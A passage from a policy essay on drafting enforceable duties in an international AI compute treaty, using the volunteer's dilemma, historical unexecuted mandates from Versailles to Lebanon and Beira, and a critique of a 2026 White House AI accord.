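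The fourth row provides a substitute that is already in place if a government is late, which the AI Act did not have. The last row uses provisional application, under which states agree to carry out a treaty before it enters into force. An American president could probably direct federal agencies to cooperate under it, but making a private company report its training runs would need a legal basis that Congress might have to provide. Until that basis existed, the secretariat might have only voluntary declarations from American companies, and China would be unlikely to offer more.

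An agreement between two parties can fully bind them only after both ratify it. An agreement with fifty members could start once the United States, China and any ten others had ratified it, and apply only among those that had. Neither of the two main AI powers would then have to accept limits while the other stayed out, and no other member could delay inspections by itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in a similar way, after any 65 states had ratified it. However, a country with large data centres could stay outside the agreement and attract developers who wanted to avoid inspection, so members would need to restrict chip exports to it from the first day.

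## Mandates that no one carried out

An agreement with staff, money and a start date can still fail if everyone entitled to act leaves the work to someone else. An unexecuted mandate is a task that a treaty or an international body approved but no actor carried out. Game theory offers one explanation of how this can happen even when every state wants the task done. Five mandates, dating from 1919 to the present, show where that explanation does and does not apply.

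### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose the example agreement has fifty members, and several have satellite images of the data centre in Inner Mongolia. Any member may request a challenge inspection. All would benefit from one, but the government that requests it will anger China and may lose trade, so each would prefer that another government ask.

The sociologist Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n actors decides whether to act without seeing what the others do, and anyone who acts loses c. If at least one acts, all of them gain b, which is larger than c; otherwise nobody gains anything.

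An actor does best to act only if nobody else will. It then gains b − c instead of nothing, whereas if someone else acts, it gains b by doing nothing and only b − c by acting too. The game therefore has n equilibria (outcomes in which no actor can do better by changing its own choice alone) with exactly one volunteer. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot reach these without coordination.

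If the actors are identical and cannot coordinate, each acts with the same probability. Let q be the probability that an actor does nothing.

- An actor who acts gains b − c for certain.
- An actor who does nothing gains b unless all n − 1 others also do nothing, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Its expected gain is b(1 − q^(n−1)).

An actor leaves its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it. Setting their values equal gives b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q^(n−1) = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n actors do nothing is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

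If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor acts | Chance that no one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

The last column rises because, for any one actor, the chance that all the others do nothing has to stay at 20%, whatever the size of the group. If it were lower, each actor would rely on the others, and if it were higher, each would act. The chance that no one acts is this 20% multiplied by that actor's own chance of doing nothing, which rises towards 100% as the group grows.

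Every actor's expected gain is also b − c, the same as if it had volunteered, so the group gets no advantage from needing only one volunteer.

Assigning a duty is a way for governments to coordinate. If an agreement names one government and the rest can be expected to do nothing, the named government is better off acting as long as its benefit from acting (b) exceeds its cost (c). In theory, it would then act without the threat of a penalty. If the cost exceeds the benefit, however, naming it is not enough.

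### Evidence from experiments and differences between states

*Let George Do It* quotes the economist Mancur Olson, who concluded in 1965, before the game existed, that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing what its members collectively need.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the prediction in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups had at least one volunteer more often.

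Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding random variation in people's choices to the model. Suppose that generosity or confusion gives each person at least a 5% chance of volunteering, however many others are present. In a group of 50, the chance that nobody volunteers is then at most 8%, compared with 19% in the original model. They also found that some people were much more willing to volunteer than others, which would also make it more likely that someone in a large group volunteers.

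It is uncertain how far this should reassure treaty drafters. Governments seldom accuse a great power or send an army abroad by mistake, so random variation probably helps less than it does among laboratory subjects. Differences between states matter more. A neighbour with a strong army may gain so much from acting that it would act alone, and the other states may know this and leave the task to it.

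States can also watch each other. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that each actor then delays in the hope that another will move first, and the delay harms them all. If an AI training run takes a month, a response after five weeks may achieve very little.

States depart from the model in two other ways that make failure more likely. One volunteer may not be enough, because a military operation can need one country's soldiers and another's aircraft. And some states may not want anyone to act. In the five cases below, authority, duty and capacity were divided as follows:

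| Mandate | Authority | Duty | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating German arms, 1927–1935 | The League of Nations Council | Germany had to cooperate, but nobody had to investigate | A procedure and lists of experts, but no standing inspectorate |
| Supplying forces to the UN, from 1945 | The Security Council | UN members, once they had agreed on terms with the Council | The armed forces of the members |
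| Protecting aid in eastern Zaire, 1996 | States working with the UN Secretary-General | Nobody | Canada in part, with American aircraft and intelligence |
| Disarming militias in Lebanon, from 2004 | The Lebanese state, with UN help | Nobody by name in the 2004 resolution | A weak army and UN troops with a supporting role |
| Stopping oil at Beira, 1966–1975 | Britain | Britain by name | The Royal Navy |

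### The League's right to investigate German arms

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied officers checked whether Germany complied. They carried out 33,381 control missions, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992). About 400 officers did the work with 1,000 supporting staff, and Germany paid for it.

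For the period after they left, Article 213 required Germany to provide "every facility for any investigation" that the Council of the League of Nations considered necessary. The Council, a committee of member governments, could decide by majority vote, so Germany could not block an investigation alone. But the Council was not obliged to start one, and no government was obliged to ask for one.

Tanner recounts that the French delegation proposed mandatory verification by the Council if Germany violated the military clauses. President Wilson opposed an automatic rule and suggested wording that left the decision to the Council.

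The League did prepare for investigations. The U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, an annotated text of the treaty, describes a scheme that the Council adopted in September 1924. Any League member could send the Council information that warranted an investigation. A committee of military officers would propose a programme each year, and at least three experts of different nationalities would carry out any local inquiry. In March 1925 the Council gave these teams extensive rights of entry and search, as well as diplomatic immunity. In June it asked Germany and the three other defeated states covered by the scheme to confirm that they would cooperate, but none did.

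The Allied commission withdrew on 31 January 1927. By then Germany had a seat on the Council. Some military experts stayed until 1930 without the right to inspect sites, according to Tanner, and the Council never used its right of investigation against Germany.

There were ample grounds for suspicion. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, listed eight kinds of German violation, including illegal recruiting and experiments with forbidden weapons. In Paris, a committee under Marshal Foch kept sending complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that had overseen German disarmament. The British member refused to sign protests, arguing that such complaints should now go to the League Council. But no government took them to the Council, and the conference dissolved in 1931.

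Statements by British ministers show how easily a right to investigate can go unused when no one has a duty to use it. In December 1920 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the House of Commons that the need for a League investigation had not yet arisen because the Allied commissions were at work (Hansard (1920), the record of British parliamentary debates). In 1932 the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, said that the "duty" of ensuring compliance had passed to the League Council (Hansard (1932)). Asked how this worked, he said he believed the Council had taken over the Allies' jurisdiction, but that he spoke "subject to correction".

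In May 1934 the MP Geoffrey Mander asked the government to propose an inquiry under Article 213. Anthony Eden replied that he could make no statement while disarmament talks continued (Hansard (1934)). In Hansard's *Germany armaments*, another MP cited Marshal Pétain's warning that Germany had rearmed to its 1914 level and asked for a statement on German compliance. Simon said this would need consideration.

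This was partly a volunteer's dilemma. Any League member could have raised the matter, but each could expect to damage its relations with Germany by doing so. Hungary's neighbours did come forward when they had more at stake. On 1 January 1928, Austrian customs officers seized five wagonloads of machine-gun parts from Italy at a station on the Hungarian border. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia asked the Council to intervene under the equivalent article of Hungary's peace treaty. The U.S. State Department says this was the only case the Council handled under the investigation rules. The Council could not establish where the shipment was going, and in June it expressed regret about how Hungary had handled the matter.

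The League's restraint was also easier to defend in 1930 than in 1934. Milne thought that the German army was not yet a threat to peace in Europe, but that its leaders were laying the foundations for a later expansion. On that view, an investigation would have caused a quarrel over minor breaches. However, the period around 1930 was the last in which an inquiry might have found the preparations early. When Germany openly reintroduced conscription in March 1935, the Council condemned the move and did nothing more.

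### The armed forces promised to the Security Council

The drafters of the UN Charter tried to give the UN an army. Article 43 commits all members to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council when it calls for them. The Council was to negotiate the details with members in special agreements "as soon as possible". The Charter identified who held this duty, but it set no deadline for the agreements and no default rule in case negotiations failed.

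The United Nations' *Article 43* records the only attempt to carry out the mandate. In February 1946 the Security Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of officers from the five permanent members, to study the matter. The committee reported on 30 April 1947, with rival texts for the articles its members had not agreed on.

The five permanent members disagreed mainly about what each would contribute. The Soviet Union wanted all five to provide forces of equal size and composition unless the Council approved an exception. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted contributions of comparable overall value, so that one country could provide more ships and another more soldiers. Under the Soviet plan, the country with the weakest navy could have limited the naval contribution of all five. The Soviet Union also wanted the forces to return home within 30 to 90 days of completing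 a mission, while the other four preferred no fixed limit.

The Council discussed the report in June and July 1947, failed to agree on the contributions, and adjourned on 15 July. In November 1950 the General Assembly recommended that the Council find ways to apply Article 43 as early as possible, but it did not take up the recommendation. Harvard Law School's *Arts 43–47 Primer* (2024) notes that the Council concluded no Article 43 agreements and attributes the failure to Cold War pressures.

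The missing agreements made other parts of the Charter unusable. The United Nations explains in a later commentary that Articles 44 to 47 assume that the agreements exist. Those articles would have given troop-contributing states a vote on how the Council used their forces, kept air force units ready for emergencies, and had the Military Staff Committee help to direct operations. If several duties in an agreement depend on one that is never carried out, the parties assigned the dependent duties can be left with nothing to do.

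The volunteer's dilemma is a poor explanation here, because a single willing country could not have solved the problem. All five permanent members had to agree. They had ample military capacity but no shared idea of the force they were supposed to create, and the Charter did not provide one.

Since then the Council has had to rely on states that offer their forces for a particular operation, so it must look for volunteers again in each new crisis.

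### The force that did not deploy in eastern Zaire

In the autumn of 1996 more than a million Rwandan refugees were living in camps in eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most were Hutus who had fled after the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi. Soldiers and militiamen who had taken part in the genocide controlled many of the camps and used them to launch raids into Rwanda. In October, Zairean rebels backed by Rwanda began attacking the camps, and aid workers had to leave.

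On 9 November the Security Council asked the Secretary-General to plan a humanitarian force. Six days later, in Resolution 1080, it authorised member states to use "all necessary means" to help aid agencies return and refugees go home voluntarily. The authority would last until 31 March 1997. Participating countries would pay their own costs, with help from a voluntary fund.

Canada offered to lead the force and supplied its commander, Lieutenant General Maurice Baril. Other governments offered troops, and planners expected at least 10,000. But the resolution did not oblige any country to send troops, and Canada depended on the United States for much of the transport and intelligence. The contributing governments also made clear they did not intend to disarm the militias in the camps, the most dangerous part of the problem.

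On the day of the vote, refugees began to leave Mugunga, the largest camp, after the rebels had driven off the militias. More than half a million walked back to Rwanda within days. Rwanda said the force was no longer necessary, and governments that had been reluctant to send troops now had a good reason to wait. They could not agree on how many refugees remained in Zaire, with estimates ranging from roughly 200,000 to 700,000.

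Baril set up a headquarters in Uganda, and planners reduced the operation to possible airdrops of food. In mid-December Canada recommended ending the mission, which closed on 31 December without deploying its main force. Over the following months, rebels and Rwandan soldiers pursued the remaining refugees westwards across Zaire. A 2010 report by the UN human rights office concluded that attacks on Hutu refugees had probably killed several tens of thousands of people.

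The force might not have prevented those deaths. The refugees were dispersing through forests far from the airports it could have used, and none of the contributors had promised to fight the rebels. The return to Rwanda had also removed much of the original need for the force. But the Council had no procedure for deciding whether the rest of the task still mattered, or for finding another leader if Canada withdrew. Its authorisation remained valid for another three months, but there was nobody to use it.

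This case resembles a volunteer's dilemma more closely than the Article 43 negotiations do. The simplest form of the model, in which one volunteer is enough, would have predicted success because Canada volunteered. Its offer did not produce an operation because the mission needed several contributors, and each could wait for the others. Assigning a duty only to the lead country would not have solved this unless someone else had a duty to provide the aircraft.

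### Lebanon's militias

Security Council Resolution 1559, adopted on 2 September 2004 by nine votes with six abstentions, called for the "disbanding and disarmament of all Lebanese and non-Lebanese militias". This mainly concerned Hezbollah, the Shia movement armed by Iran that had fought Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon. The resolution set no deadline and did not specify who would take the weapons.

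The resolution also called on foreign forces to leave Lebanon. Syria withdrew its troops in April 2005, after mass protests over the assassination of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri. This demand was worded as openly as the one on militias, but it was understood to mean Syria's troops. Syria could withdraw them on its own authority, while nobody could disarm Hezbollah as easily.

On 11 August 2006, during the war between Hezbollah and Israel, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1701. It called for an area in southern Lebanon, between the Israeli border and the Litani river, with no weapons except those of the Lebanese government and the UN force, UNIFIL. The Lebanese army was to deploy throughout the south, and UNIFIL, which was allowed to grow to 15,000 troops, was to help it create this area.

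This was more precise than the 2004 resolution, but it still gave no one a deadline for disarming Hezbollah. The duty fell most naturally to the Lebanese government, but Hezbollah was part of that government for most of the next two decades. In May 2008 the cabinet tried to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network. Hezbollah fighters took over much of western Beirut, and the cabinet reversed its decision within about a week. In the model's terms, the only actor with the legal responsibility had far more to lose than to gain by acting.

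The Council did assign the reporting to the Secretary-General, who sent it a report on states' progress on Resolution 1559 about every six months. The reports repeatedly recorded that the militias remained armed. Common estimates put Hezbollah's stock at about 15,000 rockets in 2006 and well over 100,000 by 2023.

The duty became much clearer after another war. Under the ceasefire of 27 November 2024, Lebanon undertook to dismantle unauthorised military sites, beginning in the south, and a committee chaired by the United States would monitor the ceasefire. On 5 August 2025 the Lebanese cabinet told the army to prepare a plan to bring all weapons under state control by the end of the year. The cabinet's instruction named an actor and set a date, which neither UN resolution had done.

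On 8 January 2026 the army announced that it had met the goals of the plan's first phase, which covered the area south of the Litani except places Israeli forces still held. Israel considered the progress insufficient, and Hezbollah rejected disarmament further north. In Resolution 2790 of August 2025, the Council had extended UNIFIL's mandate for the last time, to 31 December 2026, followed by a year to withdraw its troops.

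The army's progress was due to Hezbollah's weakness as well as better wording. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders in 2024, and the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria that December cut the group's main supply route from Iran. These losses made it possible for the government to give the army a deadline. A similar order in 2008 would probably have led to more fighting, as the attempt to close the telephone network did.

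### Whether governments left the duties vague on purpose

The Lebanese case supports a rival explanation for unexecuted mandates. Governments may leave a duty vague because they don't want anyone to carry it out. Their lawyers know how to name an actor and set a deadline, and voting for a vague resolution lets governments show concern without committing to act.

Negotiating history can help show whether drafters left a task unassigned deliberately or by oversight. If they were deliberately vague, someone probably proposed a firmer commitment and others refused it. There should be no sign of a more precise proposal if they forgot.

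Article 213 fits the second pattern. France asked for mandatory verification, and Wilson rejected it. Tanner adds that the American delegation knew the US Senate would refuse to commit military staff abroad permanently, and that both the Americans and the British thought permanent controls were incompatible with Germany eventually joining the League. Later events also fit the pattern. John Morgan, a British officer on the Allied control commission, claimed that his government and its allies knew of violations but withdrew the commission to secure the Locarno treaties, the 1925 settlement with Germany. This is one participant's judgement, but it is consistent with the Council's repeated delays.

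In Lebanon, too, governments knew they were leaving out enforcement. During the negotiations on Resolution 1701, Lebanon resisted a text under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers compulsory measures, and the countries that might send troops did not want to fight Hezbollah. Two weeks after the vote, Secretary-General Kofi Annan said publicly that UN troops were not going to Lebanon to disarm Hezbollah.

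The explanation works less well for Article 43. The drafters wrote a clear obligation to provide forces, and the permanent members spent more than a year trying to agree on them. The Soviet and Western governments may each have preferred no UN army to one that favoured the other side, but this is different from hiding an unwanted duty behind vague language. The explanation fits Zaire only in part. The contributing governments avoided disarming the militias, but the Council could not easily have ordered those governments to send troops, because it had none of the agreements that Article 43 required.

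Deliberate vagueness therefore better explains the gaps in the Versailles and Lebanon texts. It can also create a volunteer's dilemma. A government that wants a violation stopped, but wants another country to bear the burden, has good reason to prefer a text that doesn't specify which country must act. Once the text exists, each government waits for the others to act.

More precise wording can help even when some governments are unwilling to act, because governments are not equally unwilling and their views change after they sign. If France had obtained its automatic rule in 1919, Eden would have had to explain in 1934 why Britain was not supporting a required investigation. Under Article 213, he could decline to comment without anyone breaking a rule. Governments can still ignore a clear duty, as the IAEA's Board did for 454 days when it delayed its second referral of Iran.

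Resolution 1559 offers a small comparison of this kind. It gave the Secretary-General a duty to report, and he did so for two decades. It assigned no one to disarm the militias, and no one did until 2025. Reporting is much easier and safer than disarming Hezbollah, so the comparison proves little about how wording affects difficult tasks. Iraq provides better evidence, because the inspections that Resolution 687 assigned there started promptly, though the Council was unusually determined after the Gulf War. A case in which the Council gave a difficult task to one country allows a stronger test.

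### What Britain could and could not do at Beira

On 11 November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence to avoid majority rule. The Security Council called on states to stop supplying Rhodesia with oil. Rhodesia had no coast, and its refinery received crude oil through a pipeline from the port of Beira in Mozambique, which Portugal then ruled.

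Britain began to patrol the approaches to Beira in March 1966, but its ships had no clear right to stop foreign tankers on the high seas. On 5 April the tanker *Joanna V* reached the port after a British warship failed to turn it back. Britain then went to the Security Council, which adopted Resolution 221 on 9 April by ten votes with five abstentions. The Council called on the British government to prevent tankers believed to be carrying oil for Rhodesia from reaching Beira, "by the use of force if necessary".

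The phrase "calls upon" is weaker than "decides", so lawyers could dispute whether Britain had a binding obligation. But it was clear which country was supposed to act, where, and against which ships. The next day a British frigate intercepted a second tanker, the *Manuela*, and the tanker did not deliver its cargo to Beira.

The patrol continued until Mozambique became independent in June 1975. More than 70 British warships took part over nine years, and the pipeline remained closed. This mandate was carried out far more fully than the League's unused right to investigate or the mandate for the Zaire force.

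Britain had asked for the job, so the Beira patrol is not a clean test of the effect of naming an actor. Britain was already patrolling and needed legal authority more than an instruction. To that extent, the case fits the rival explanation that the Council wrote a precise duty because the country concerned wanted one. Later years provide better evidence for the value of naming Britain. The patrol was expensive and ministers knew that it was not stopping Rhodesia's oil, but ending it would have meant openly abandoning a task that the Council had given Britain by name. Both Labour and Conservative governments kept the ships there.

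Rhodesia got its oil by other routes, by road and rail from South Africa and by rail from Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), a port in southern Mozambique that Resolution 221 did not cover. In December 1966 the Council banned all UN members from supplying oil to Rhodesia. South Africa and Portugal did not comply, and no one was assigned to stop fuel at their borders.

Britain did not want that task. South Africa was an important market for British companies, so successive governments avoided an economic confrontation with it. A patrol limited to Beira let Britain show that it was enforcing sanctions at a cost it was willing to accept. The duty was precisely worded, but it was deliberately narrow.

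The British government also had a conflict of interest, because it partly owned BP. In 1978 an official inquiry led by the lawyer Thomas Bingham found that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped to keep Rhodesia supplied with fuel. Under one arrangement, the French company Total sent fuel from South Africa to Rhodesia, and the British companies gave Total replacement fuel for its South African customers. Ministers learned of this in the late 1960s and did not stop it, although the Royal Navy was turning back tankers in the Mozambique Channel at the time.

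So a named actor can perform its duty well without achieving the agreement's purpose. The Council had asked Britain to close one port, and Britain did so. Keeping oil from Rhodesia would also have required duties for the countries that controlled the other routes, someone able to enforce those duties, and a check on the companies in Britain itself.

The same could happen under the example agreement. American inspectors could visit every declared data centre in China on time while a Shanghai laboratory rented 50,000 chips in a third country and trained its model there. The United States would have received no warning of the training run.

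## Writing clauses that leave no duty unassigned

Resolution 221 gave the Beira patrol to Britain by name, but even its legal force was open to dispute, because the Security Council had only "called upon" Britain to act. Drafters therefore have to settle a clause's verb first, and then specify who must do what, and when.

### What legal verbs do

| Wording | Usual effect | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
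| "Shall" or "undertakes" in a treaty | An obligation | The party named is in breach |
| "Decides" in a Security Council resolution | An obligation on the states addressed | Those states breach the UN Charter |
| "May" in a treaty | Permission | No one is in breach |
| "Authorizes" in a resolution | Permission, often for something otherwise unlawful | No one is in breach |
| "Calls upon" in a resolution | Usually an appeal, sometimes an obligation | Governments can argue either way |
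| "Should" | A recommendation | No one is in breach, though critics may object |

Governments take these differences seriously. On the last day of the Paris climate talks in 2015, the draft stated that rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The American delegation objected because a new binding target might have needed the Senate's consent, which President Obama had little chance of getting. UN officials read out the change from "shall" to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening.

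The phrase "calls upon" causes the most trouble. In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held that a paragraph in a Security Council resolution calling upon states to avoid certain dealings with South Africa over Namibia was binding. The court considered the wording, the debates, the UN Charter articles behind the resolution and the wider circumstances, all of which lawyers can easily disagree about. In 2010 the Security Council decided that Iran "shall not" work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Resolution 2231 of 2015 only called upon Iran not to do so, and Iran maintained that its later launches broke no obligation. Governments that accept that the old sanctions returned in 2025 regard the stricter wording as back in force.

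A clause can also use "shall" and still require very little. An official who "shall consider" an inspection can comply by discussing it briefly. "Inspections shall take place" obliges no one in particular to carry them out.

### The parts of a duty clause

A complete duty clause has seven parts:

1. Holder: one named body or office, not "the parties".
2. Action: something an outsider could see the holder do, such as sending a team.
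3. Trigger: a fact that someone can check without a vote.
4. Deadline: a number of hours or days from the trigger.
5. Resources: money, staff and access that the holder can use without asking the party it is checking.
6. Report: a statement of what the holder did, with a date and a recipient.
7. Substitute: the body that takes over if the holder fails.

The earlier duty tables had no column for reports. Without a report, the substitute may not learn that the deadline has passed and that it now has to act.

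### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It fills one page and covers four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. A company is to:

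- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them as well
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

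In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin examines the accord's verbs. He used to be deputy director of the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He finds "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

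Martin is right about the central sentence, but the accord also ends by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is firmer than a belief. However, the companies decide for themselves what the controls they are committing to will be. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, notes that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and offers no way to measure them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, likewise objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

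Trump called his AI safety accord "morally binding", but safety advocates say that does not make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, names no auditors and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. Auditors report their findings to a committee of the audited company's own board.

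The signatories have a reasonable case for starting this way. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Six competitors signed it after one meeting, whereas a law would have taken months at best. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the framework in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The National Law Review adds that AI companies may have technical knowledge that regulators and other outsiders lack, and that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become outdated.

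The argument about obsolescence applies to detailed technical rules but not to duty holders and deadlines, since a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date will not go out of date when models improve. A voluntary text can also be precise. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments published at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the original signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. That promise specifies an action and what triggers it, although the companies set the thresholds themselves.

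*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told Sanger that the drafters knew pledges alone would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Sanger thinks the new accord goes further in that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. But the clause on auditors mentions only "independent assessments", which a company could arrange without embedding anyone.

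### What has happened under the accord

At the signing, Trump promised to name someone to oversee the agreement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force must deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

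Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table shows how fully the accord and the December meeting supply the seven parts of a duty clause.

| Part | Accord of 29 September | Added on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Each company | Nothing |
| Action | The four layers | Announce a process for introducing the controls; adopt minimum internal standards |
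| Trigger | The company trains and deploys frontier models | Nothing |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2026 for the internal team, the auditor and the announcement; 31 January 2027 for the standards |
| Resources | Not specified | Nothing |
| Report | To the company's board committee | The committee is to review compliance, and companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January |
| Substitute | None | None |

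The new dates are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They also support the case for a voluntary start, since the companies accepted them nine weeks after signing. But the board committees may meet on the day the standards are due, and an auditor hired on 31 December would have had only a month to work. The first reviews will probably show that a company has set up its controls, but not that they work. If a company misses a date, nobody has a stated duty to respond.

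### One clause rewritten in three steps

A careless draft of the example agreement might contain this sentence:

> Undeclared training runs may be investigated.

It gives permission to nobody in particular. The first revision adds a holder and changes the verb:

> The joint technical secretariat shall investigate undeclared training runs.

If the secretariat now ignores a suspicious site in Shanghai, it breaks the agreement. The cost is that neither government can quietly drop a case to protect a trade negotiation. The sentence also contains a trap. The secretariat cannot know that a run is undeclared until it has investigated, so its director could plausibly claim that the duty had not yet arisen. The trigger must therefore be a sign of a violation and not the violation itself:

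> If a declared site has more than 1 million unexplained chip-hours in a week, or its sensors send no data, and the operator does not account for this within 48 hours, the secretariat shall immediately order an inspection. Inspectors shall reach the site within 48 hours of the order.

The director can no longer delay, and the operator knows what it must explain. But this version is narrower than the first, which also covered undeclared sites such as the one in Inner Mongolia. Drafters should keep a permission as well as the duty: "The secretariat may also investigate any other sign of an undeclared run." Governments can still request challenge inspections.

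The revision has also introduced a new gap, because "inspectors shall reach the site" does not identify whose inspectors. The third revision replaces that sentence:

> The inspection agency of the government that does not host the site shall have a team there within 48 hours of the order, using inspectors whom the host has already approved. The agency shall report to both governments and the secretariat within 5 days of the end of the inspection. If no team arrives in time, the secretariat shall send its own within a further 24 hours, at the expense of the government that failed to send one.

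The clause now has all seven parts, and the two governments can still jointly cancel the order within 12 hours. This version costs more because the secretariat must keep a team ready that it may seldom use. Salaries for twenty people, half paid $130,000 a year and half $500,000, would total $6.3 million annually. China might also object that a failed American visit would bring a second team, so the clause should make clear that the secretariat's visit replaces the American one.

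### Default rules

The treaty on the safety of ships at sea shows how much difference a default rule can make. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the members accepted it. Governments adopted several amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

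That rule keeps neglect from blocking a change but still lets governments oppose it, which makes it a good model for updating the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The secretariat could propose a new figure each year, and it would apply after 60 days unless either government objected. A government that disliked the change would have to object openly rather than ignore the proposal.

Inspections and rulings need a stronger default, under which the process continues unless both governments stop it. An inspection checks whether the governments are keeping a promise they have already made, while lowering a threshold requires them to make a new one. Few states would sign an agreement that let someone else extend their obligations over their objection, but a state that has accepted inspections has less ground to complain when one takes place.

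Even when a clause sets a default outcome, someone still has to carry it out. UN sanctions on Iran returned by default in 2025, but the committee that oversees them did almost nothing.

### Substitute holders

A substitute is useful only if it can act when the first holder cannot. Suppose each of two inspection teams fails to arrive 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 1% of cases. But if half of each team's failures come from a shared cause, such as the host closing its airports, both fail in about 5% of cases. The substitute should therefore have its own budget, its own visas and, if possible, staff already in the host country.

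Naming a substitute can also make the first duty-holder careless. An American agency might skip an awkward visit if it knew the secretariat would go instead, which is a small-scale volunteer's dilemma. Charging the agency for the replacement visit and naming it in a report on the failure both reduce that temptation.

### Temporary emergency powers

Some decisions cannot wait for two governments to agree. For example, a new training method might let developers use half the computing power to build models as capable as those a treaty's computing threshold was meant to cover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) outlines a draft treaty in which the head of the technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days. After that, the change would need unanimous approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China.

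The expiry date makes the power easier to accept, but it also lets either government end the change by withholding its vote. A developer might also postpone its declaration for a month. In the example agreement, the director should have to publish the evidence on the first day, and both governments should have to vote before the thirtieth day. The director should not be able to renew the change on the same evidence, because a temporary power could then become permanent.

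### Duties to give reasons

States that will not accept a duty to act may still accept a duty to explain why they have not acted. Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto to debate it and give the state that cast it a chance to explain. Permanent members still use their vetoes, but they know a public debate will follow.

In the example agreement, this device could narrow the gap left by challenge inspections, which a government may choose not to request. A government with evidence of an undeclared data centre would have 30 days to request an inspection or give the secretariat written reasons for not doing so. The reasons would expire after 60 days, and the government would have to decide again. Officials might cite "national security" each time. An honest answer could reveal an intelligence source, so the secretariat would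 have to keep the answers confidential, which would weaken the public pressure that makes the duty useful. Even so, a named official would have to sign a decision that could otherwise go unrecorded.

### Objections to precise duties

The change of one word in Paris is good evidence that precise duties can deter states from signing. But Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. On that view, a government has little reason to sign a vague agreement, because it gains no assurance. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though any member can face a challenge inspection.

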